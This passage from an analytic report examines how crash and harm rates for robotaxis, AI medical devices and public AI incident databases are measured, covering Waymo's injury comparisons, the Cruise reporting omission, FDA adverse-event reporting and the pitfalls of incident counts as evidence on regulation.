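| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 56 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 1,024 |

Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo had about 182. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but 54 per cent of the expected crashes, so an error in its human baseline would affect the overall figure more than an error in any other city's.

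To estimate the uncertainty from chance, Waymo treats crashes as independent random events. On that assumption, 182 crashes are consistent with a true rate between about 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles, far below the human rate. Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes where the human baseline predicts 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent, treating the human rate as exact. Because the count is so small, a missing police report could also change it noticeably. If Waymo cannot get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category, and one extra crash would raise the total by a third.

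Kusano and colleagues broke their results down into eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 per cent less common for Waymo than for human drivers (interval 87 to 99 per cent). Airbag crashes at intersections were 91 per cent less common (interval 76 to 98 per cent). None of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo.

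These intervals account only for chance, not for any error from a human baseline that covers the wrong streets or a national estimate of unreported crashes that does not fit San Francisco. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between places and that no perfect comparison exists.

### Checking the company's figures

Waymo supplies the mileage, employs the researchers and benefits from a good result. Its crash reports are easier to trust than its mileage, because NHTSA can penalise false reports and Waymo lists the reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis. Outsiders cannot check the mileage in the same way. But Waymo's injury rate would match the human rate only if the company had overstated its mileage more than fivefold, which seems very unlikely. A much smaller error could matter if the gap between Waymo and human drivers were narrow.

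Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, handled the difference in reporting another way. They left the police figures for human drivers uncorrected and tried to identify which automated-vehicle crashes a person would have reported. After discarding incidents on private property, incidents with a human at the wheel and events that were not really crashes, they had 736 cases with a usable narrative. The three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that only 22 per cent were, or might have been, serious enough.

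Waymo was the only company to publish its miles, so no other company's crash rate could be calculated. It had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

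This range does not include the uncertainty in the researchers' judgements, which relied on narratives that the companies wrote. But for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, about 203 of its driverless crashes would have had to qualify, more than three times as many as the researchers counted, so moderate disagreement about individual cases could not account for the difference.

The results for individual cities agree less well with Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 per cent lower than the human one in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's page shows the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 per cent. The two analyses cover different years and outcomes, and their human baselines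 differ. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. If central San Francisco has more crashes per mile than its suburbs, as seems likely, the IIHS baseline is too low for Waymo's routes and understates the benefit. Both analyses favour Waymo in San Francisco, but the size of the advantage there is much less certain than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

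Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the overall driving population and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. That population includes old cars and drunk drivers, so it may not represent the driving that robotaxis would replace in a particular city. Against human drivers in the latest vehicles with driver assistance, the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86 and 90 per cent. However, staff from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the comparison together, so it is not independent evidence.

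When companies don't publish their mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports on automated driving, and states that the method cannot give rates. Waymo's figures show how the mix alone could wrongly suggest a problem with one type of crash. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers, but Waymo's rate of these collisions is 48 per cent lower than the human rate. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates of other types of crash are even further below the human rates.

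Even an accurate crash rate misses some dangerous behaviour. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and NHTSA's chief has complained about automated vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. When a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the crash rate includes the miles it drove but records no crash. The Order does not collect near misses, so regulators must learn about these failures from other sources.

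### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used a human baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

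Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be at most 5 per cent when r equals the human rate:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles to meet the same one-in-twenty standard. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

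The formula also gives the highest death rate consistent with n miles without a death, which is about 3 ÷ n at 95 per cent confidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, the formula gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The absence of deaths was therefore weak evidence that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

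Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to RAND's figure, but the formula for zero deaths requires a separate count of deaths, and Waymo's page combines them with serious injuries. RAND's human baseline also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. The calculation assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one, especially if the update changes how the car behaves in an emergency.

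Injuries provide evidence much sooner. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the same calculation requires only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Researchers therefore study injuries and airbag deployments first, but they have to assume that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes this assumption more plausible for Waymo, but injury data would still miss a rare failure that injures few people and kills most of them.

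### What Cruise left out

Everything above relies on companies describing their crashes honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although its staff already knew about it.

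Cruise had video of the whole event. Its staff played it, or tried to, in meetings with regulators the next day, but did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that connection problems had disrupted the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The department said it learned about the later movement from another government agency, then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

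NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 and placed it under closer supervision. The fine was about 1 per cent of the maximum that the current Order sets for a related series of violations. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fines, because it stopped the driverless service in California.

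Omitting the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the crash would have counted as one injury crash either way. But NHTSA lacked the fact that revealed a defect, which was that the car could not detect a person underneath it before pulling over. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure that companies report the crashes they should. Those checks are better at finding unreported crashes than at finding details missing from a crash report. In Cruise's case, the full account depended on video that the company held.

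### Safer cars and the effect of the Order

The comparison with human drivers estimates how many people would have been hurt if humans had driven Waymo's miles, but an evaluator judging the Order would need to know how many people Waymo's cars would have hurt if companies had never had to report crashes. Waymo had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes even without the Order, and Cruise's collapse gave it another.

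The usual substitutes for that missing comparison are not available. Before the Order began in 2021, Waymo had driven too little without a human driver to give a useful baseline crash rate, with only 74,000 such miles in Phoenix in 2020. The Order took effect nationwide, as ASRS did, so there was no obvious US comparison group. Since 2014, California had required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes, so crash reporting there did not begin with the Order.

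The Order is most likely to reduce harm through investigations and recalls. NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. An evaluator could take a recall that began with such reports and check whether the crashes it was meant to prevent became rarer per mile, compared with crashes the repair should not have affected. That would require data on miles driven with the system engaged, which NHTSA does not routinely collect. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction cannot replace such a study because it does not measure the Order's effect on injuries.

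## AI medical devices: mandatory reports without a count of use

Makers of medical devices sold in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a product may have killed or seriously injured someone. This rule covers devices that contain AI, of which the FDA had authorised 950 by August 2024. But nobody has to tell the FDA how often doctors or patients use a device, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate like Waymo's crashes per mile. Many AI errors also go unreported because a wrong prediction seldom looks like a device malfunction.

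### Who must report

The table follows the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer, importer or hospital learns of the event.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
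| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the manufacturer within 30 days, on the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty |

Manufacturers have only 5 working days to report if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Patients and individual clinicians may report voluntarily.

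The duty to report malfunctions applies even when nobody was hurt, which makes this partly a mandatory near-miss scheme. But hospital staff are often the ones who see a device fail, and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. The manufacturer may therefore hear of a failure only if someone chooses to complain.

The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, reports contain errors, there may be no verification that the device caused the event, and the FDA lacks data on how often people use each device. MAUDE also has no field for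 whether AI was involved, so researchers have to search for reports that match a list of AI devices.

Even the number of events is uncertain, because manufacturers may sometimes combine several events in one summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 such reports, which covered 159,503 events. Errors on the form left 11,902 of those events out of the count, and 55 per cent of the reports missed the 30-day deadline. The study covered all kinds of device, and 91 per cent of the events involved the highest-risk class, so its figures may not apply to AI devices.

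The FDA is replacing MAUDE. It announced the change on 11 March 2026 and planned the switch for May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*, but in July the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still described the move as yet to come. The new system will combine seven databases, and the FDA says it will publish reports in real time, which should help people notice clusters of failures sooner. The system still won't record how often devices are used, and the FDA warns that its reports, like MAUDE's, can't be used to estimate rates.

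### What the AI reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these reports. It covers 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. All the devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

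Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples had 319, mostly for misidentifications, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. The paper says that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but this conflicts with its table, in which the four largest product categories make up 82 per cent.

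Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the concentration of reports does not show that the products are unusually dangerous. Many of the glucose monitor's malfunction reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A regulator that ranked devices by number of reports would put the glucose monitor far ahead of this platform, even though the platform's failure could leave a patient without help in an emergency.

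Many reports also lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI device reports | All device reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts printed in the paper give 65 per cent for the second row rather than 73, but 65 is still well above the general figure. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because a model can work well for the patients it was trained on and badly for others. Without the locations, an analyst cannot check whether errors cluster in hospitals with a different mix of patients.

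An event's category can also mislead. Only two reports recorded a death, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

In another report, a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors referred the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts rather than its software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label. That seems too strict, since the rules list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, and the patient received a wrong result from the product. But anyone counting injuries caused by AI models would need to exclude this one, and could do so only by reading the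 narrative.

### Why a wrong prediction leaves no report

Suppose a hospital's software sorts chest scans by urgency and places a patient with a blood clot in the lung near the bottom of the queue. A radiologist finds the clot four hours later, but the patient dies that night. The hospital will report the death only if someone knows that software set the order, notices that it ranked this scan wrongly, and suspects that the delay contributed. Lung clots often kill people, so the staff have little reason to look for another explanation.

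Clinicians may not know that AI was involved. Santoro notes that a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of AI outputs, most of which run in the background. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one per cent said yes, 34 per cent said no and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but if a third of the people who manage safety are unsure whether they have seen an AI error, many errors probably go unreported.

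ECRI has since added a way to report AI errors and near misses, including those involving tools that are not FDA-authorised devices. Hospitals could use it to report wrong outputs that a clinician caught in time, which they don't have to report to the FDA. Like ASRS, it relies on people noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

Other faults cannot appear in a report about one patient. If a model gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the model may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives 100 patients an 80 per cent chance each when only 30 have the disease. The model is badly wrong, but someone can see this only by comparing its predictions with the results for the whole group.

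The same is true when a model becomes less accurate as the patient population changes, or makes more errors for one ethnic group than another. A tool can also be so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, in which case nobody has a malfunction to report.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients receive similar results. This would provide information that individual event reports cannot, although manufacturers can report only the changes they know about. The quarterly reports could also include the number of times the software ran, which many manufacturers could probably count automatically.

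### Recalls as a second source

Recalls are a partial check on the reports, because a manufacturer can find a fault and recall a device before anyone reports harm. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Forty-three (4.8 per cent) had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The most common type of problem recorded was with how people used the device, which affected 12 of the 43.

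The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. They found no matching record in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have caught the fault early, and a search by device name can miss reports. Even so, an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

Reports may also reduce harm by helping to prompt recalls. Among devices that appeared only in MAUDE, 6 of 36 (17 per cent) had a recall, compared with 2.7 per cent of those that appeared in neither source. But a widely used device tends to generate more reports and give its manufacturer more chances to discover a fault, so reports and recalls could be correlated even if no report ever prompted a recall.

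The study also compared recall rates for AI devices that the FDA authorised with and without a clinical performance study, which tests a device in a clinical setting. Of the 218 devices without one, 7.8 per cent had a recall, compared with 2.6 per cent of the 505 with one. If clinical performance studies caused this difference, requiring them could prevent many recalls.

Most of the difference disappears when Ren and colleagues account for other characteristics of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The plausible ranges, 1.6 to 16.8 per cent and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent, overlap almost completely. Manufacturers that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, just as companies that join voluntary programmes may differ from those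 that don't.

The recall figures are also rates per authorised device, so they do not account for how much each device is used. A product in one clinic counts as much as a product in a thousand hospitals.

### Three ways to count use

A hospital could measure its use of AI by counting any of Santoro's three denominators: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters such as hospital stays.

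Suppose a hospital uses a tool to estimate every hour each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a year, the tool is active during 8,000 stays averaging 75 hours, so it produces 600,000 scores. Clinicians respond to 2,400 alerts. Reviewers later find 12 patients who came to harm after the tool misjudged their risk. The last column shows what would happen if the vendor updated the scores every 15 minutes, with no change in the alerts or the harm.

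| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms per 1,000 | Harms per 1,000 with scores every 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model outputs | 600,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 2,400 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient encounters | 8,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A vendor could cut the rate per output by three-quarters by running the model more often, without making any patient safer.

The rate per decision has a different weakness, which is that it can leave out cases of sepsis that the tool misses. Suppose 9 of the 12 patients scored too low to trigger an alert. Clinicians had no recommendation to respond to, so those 9 harms did not arise from an AI-assisted decision as Santoro defines it. If the hospital counted only the other 3, it would report 1.25 harms per 1,000 decisions.

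The rate per encounter includes those patients, but it counts a stay in which nobody looked at the score the same as one in which the score determined treatment. It is probably the best of the three for judging patients' overall risk, because changing how often the model runs or sends alerts does not affect the number of stays. A hospital could still lower the rate by activating the tool for thousands of low-risk patients.

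### What hospitals would have to log

To calculate all three rates, a hospital would have to log every output, its time and software version, whether a clinician saw it, and what the clinician did next. It would also have to record what happened to each patient afterwards, including patients with low scores, to find missed cases.

Most electronic health records do not consistently flag diagnoses and treatment recommendations that AI has informed. Santoro thinks better logging could fix this, but says current systems cannot record enough to trace a patient's outcome to a particular AI output. He also wants harm rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, since a low average can hide a high rate in one group. Federal rules on health care AI mostly require developers to describe their training data and how they manage bias. The Department of Health and Human Services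 has proposed dropping some of those disclosures.

Even complete logs would not show whether the AI caused the harm. Patients with sepsis are very ill, and some would come to harm under any system. Suppose that, across the 8,000 stays, 40 patients with sepsis came to harm because treatment was late or mistaken, including the 12 for whom the tool's risk estimate was wrong. The tool prevented 20 cases of harm if 60 patients would have come to harm without it, but added 10 if only 30 would have.

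To find out which is closer to the truth, the hospital would need to compare similar patients treated with and without the tool, for example by introducing it first in randomly chosen wards. It would have to count all harm from late or mistaken treatment in both groups, because wards without the tool have no AI errors to count. MAUDE collects reports of suspected failures but not of patients whose sepsis the tool caught in time, so even perfect reporting could not show whether the tool helped more people than it harmed.

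## Public AI incident databases: counts drawn mainly from the news

For most uses of AI, including chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, nobody has to report harm the way medical device makers must report it to the FDA. Newer reporting laws cover only the most serious events. Public databases partly fill this gap, mostly with events reported in the news. They show what kinds of failure happen, but their yearly totals are poor evidence of whether regulation works, because the totals depend on press coverage and on how each database defines and merges events.

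### How four databases find events

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news story or another public document, and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about an event go into its existing entry. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) counted 1,597 incidents in the database on 27 July 2026.

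The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If the articles point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. For example, a lawsuit filed a year after a death would add a document to AIID's existing entry but could add a new event to the OECD's count.

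The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the repository defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that comes to public attention and that caused or could have caused harm. This definition excludes failures that companies keep secret.

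The fourth database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all its events from AIID, so a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, by the tracker's developer, Mylius (2025), describes an early version in which the model summarised each incident and listed the harms, then rated their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. In spot checks, about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not yet completed a systematic validation.

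### How definitions change the count

Globaïa's *Real-world incident record* puts the OECD monitor's total at more than 14,000 entries, nearly nine times AIID's. The figure is second-hand, and the same page lists more than 5,000 entries for AIID, probably because it counts source documents instead of incidents. The OECD gives two growth rates for its monitor, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day, without explaining the difference. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month, which fits the lower rate.

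Part of the gap between the two databases probably comes from the OECD's automated search and from late coverage that the monitor counts again. The definitions also differ, and the table applies them to four events. The first three AIID classifications follow AIID's own examples. The classifications for the other two databases are interpretations of their definitions.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
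| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
| The robot detects its own fault and stops | Usually left out | Arguably a hazard | Arguably an incident, if it becomes public |
| Researchers show that altered road signs can fool an AI system | "Issue", kept separate from incidents | Hazard | Probably left out |
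| The robot breaks a worker's arm | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public |

The AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It therefore usually omits events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, though these matter most for judging safety measures. A robot that often malfunctions but always stops itself would look the same in the database as one that never malfunctions.

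Counting only incidents that caused actual harm can greatly reduce a total. The AI Incident Database lists 41 of 100 early entries as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. A harm-only definition would have kept between 41 and 85 of them, depending on how many of the unclear cases caused harm.

Editors must also decide where one incident ends and another begins. In January 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create an incident for every image in a campaign, although an event within a campaign can have its own entry if it is useful and well documented. Under these rules, an episode with many thousands of victims might be a handful of entries or only one, the same as a court filing with invented citations. *Lessons for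 Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. The open problems listed by Sidhu and colleagues include how to count repeated failures and harm spread across many people.

### Why yearly totals cannot score a regulation

AIID's incident reports rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Regulation could add to that scrutiny, since investigations and fines give journalists more to write about. Even a law that doesn't require incident reporting could therefore increase the share of incidents that AIID records.

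The total also combines events that a particular law covers with many that it does not. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 35 per cent of the reported incidents as involving systems that would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and 3 per cent as involving prohibited ones. Suppose a rule for high-risk systems cuts their incidents by 20 per cent, while all other incidents rise by 20 per cent. For every 100 incidents before the rule, there would be 106 afterwards (28 involving high-risk systems and 78 others), so the total would rise even though the rule had worked.

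The mix of incidents has changed a great deal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use rose eightfold after 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. An evaluator could look only at the types of incident that a rule covers, but often could not tell whether the rule applied to the company that built the system, because the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, for example, news reports name Meta but often not the tool that made the video.

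The databases' methods can also create apparent changes in harm. The OECD replaced its classification software in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier events, so a jump in its counts around that date could come from the new software. AIID normally dates an incident by when the harm happened, so its totals for recent years keep growing as editors add events from those years. An early comparison can therefore make the latest year look safer than it was.

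Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. A country with a free press and open courts could have more entries than a more dangerous country where companies can hide failures.

### Looking for compliance in news reports

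*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, published in May 2026, used AIID to examine whether organisations had met their duties before and after incidents. The researchers narrowed 1,365 entries to 480 from 2020 to 2026, removing categories such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. Software searched the reports for signs of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. For 77.1 per cent of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents.

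The 77.1 per cent figure is weak evidence that companies failed to monitor their products. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match has little reason to mention the vendor's performance logs. The researchers found signs of a recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5 per cent of incidents, but signs of a data-protection impact assessment in only 0.4 per cent. One would expect such a gap even if companies did both equally often, because the press reports withdrawals but seldom mentions internal assessments.

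The study also labelled missing evidence differently under the two laws. It classed 92.2 per cent of the incidents covered by GDPR as having insufficient evidence, but it classed the 77.1 per cent without evidence of monitoring as non-compliant with the AI Act. The apparent difference between the laws is therefore partly a result of this labelling.

Many of the organisations could not have broken Article 72. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, four years after the earliest incidents in the sample, and the monitoring duty did not yet apply when the study appeared. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, which account for about a third of AIID's incidents in the MIT tracker's classification. The share in the study is probably higher because the researchers removed scams and misinformation, but the main figure uses all 480 incidents, including those that did not involve high-risk systems.

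The study's most striking result is largely circular. It reports that 87.5 per cent of internally detected incidents complied at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest, and suggests that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement. But the study used the method of detection, along with keywords about monitoring, to decide whether an incident complied. Internally detected incidents would therefore tend to be coded as compliant even if monitoring had no effect on anything else. The significance test cannot correct for this, because it only confirms an association that the coding helped to create. The gap was much smaller under the NIST framework, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent, and some of the NIST indicators also rely on evidence of monitoring.

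The figure of 24 internally detected incidents has a different problem, because failures that companies find and fix quietly seldom reach AIID, as the study acknowledges. Suppose companies detect 800 of 1,000 failures themselves, and only 10 of those become public. Outsiders find the other 200, of which 190 become public. The database would show companies detecting 5 per cent of failures, the same share as in the study, although they had detected 80 per cent.

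Records from inside companies can look very different. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Monitors presumably caught most of the rest. Many faults in a cloud service never hurt anyone, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the source of the records can affect the result.

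### Following incidents into financial filings

Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether companies listed in the United States tell investors about AI incidents they are involved in, a narrower question that can be answered more reliably from public documents. Of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they kept the 307 that they could match to one of 21 listed US companies. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission over the next 12 months.

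| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies had therefore disclosed seven incidents, or 2.3 per cent. In 194 of the 278 cases with general language, that language matched only the technology or only the harm involved in the incident. In the other 84 it matched both.

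These figures depend on judgement and on a search that could miss disclosures. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal category, but removing them would lower the total only to five. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. However, 20 of the 40 came from the small group with nothing related, and only 20 from the 278 incidents with general language. Finding no misses among those 20 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent in the larger group, or roughly 39 incidents. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 15 per cent of the 307 incidents.

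Securities rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and no general US rule required them to report AI incidents during the period, so a low disclosure rate does not mean that they broke the law. The disclosed cases mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI. They did not disclose severe incidents at a clearly higher rate than minor ones, but seven disclosures are too few to rule out a large difference.

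Chincholikar and Chawla suggest using their result as a baseline for future reporting rules. This is sensible because researchers could repeat the same search after a new rule begins and see whether companies disclose more. A rise would show that companies had become more transparent, but not that harm had fallen. Researchers would also have to check that AIID's sources had not changed. If its editors began finding incidents by reading companies' filings, the share of disclosed incidents would rise even if companies reported as before.

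### Estimating what the databases miss

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later checking how many in a second catch have marks. Analysts can apply the same method, called capture–recapture, to two overlapping databases:

estimated total = (events in A × events in B) ÷ events in both

Suppose database A has 400 events, database B has 300, and 180 appear in both. A contains 60 per cent of B's events. If it also contains 60 per cent of all events, the total is 400 ÷ 0.6, or about 667. Together the two databases contain 520 different events, so about 147 would be missing from both.

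This works only if being in one database does not make an event more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the news violate this assumption, because both are likely to include widely covered events and miss events that no journalist covers. The next table shows an invented example that produces the same three counts.

| Press coverage | Events that happened | In A | In B | In both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
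| Wide | 200 | 160 | 150 | 120 |
| Limited | 600 | 240 | 150 | 60 |
| None | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 180 |

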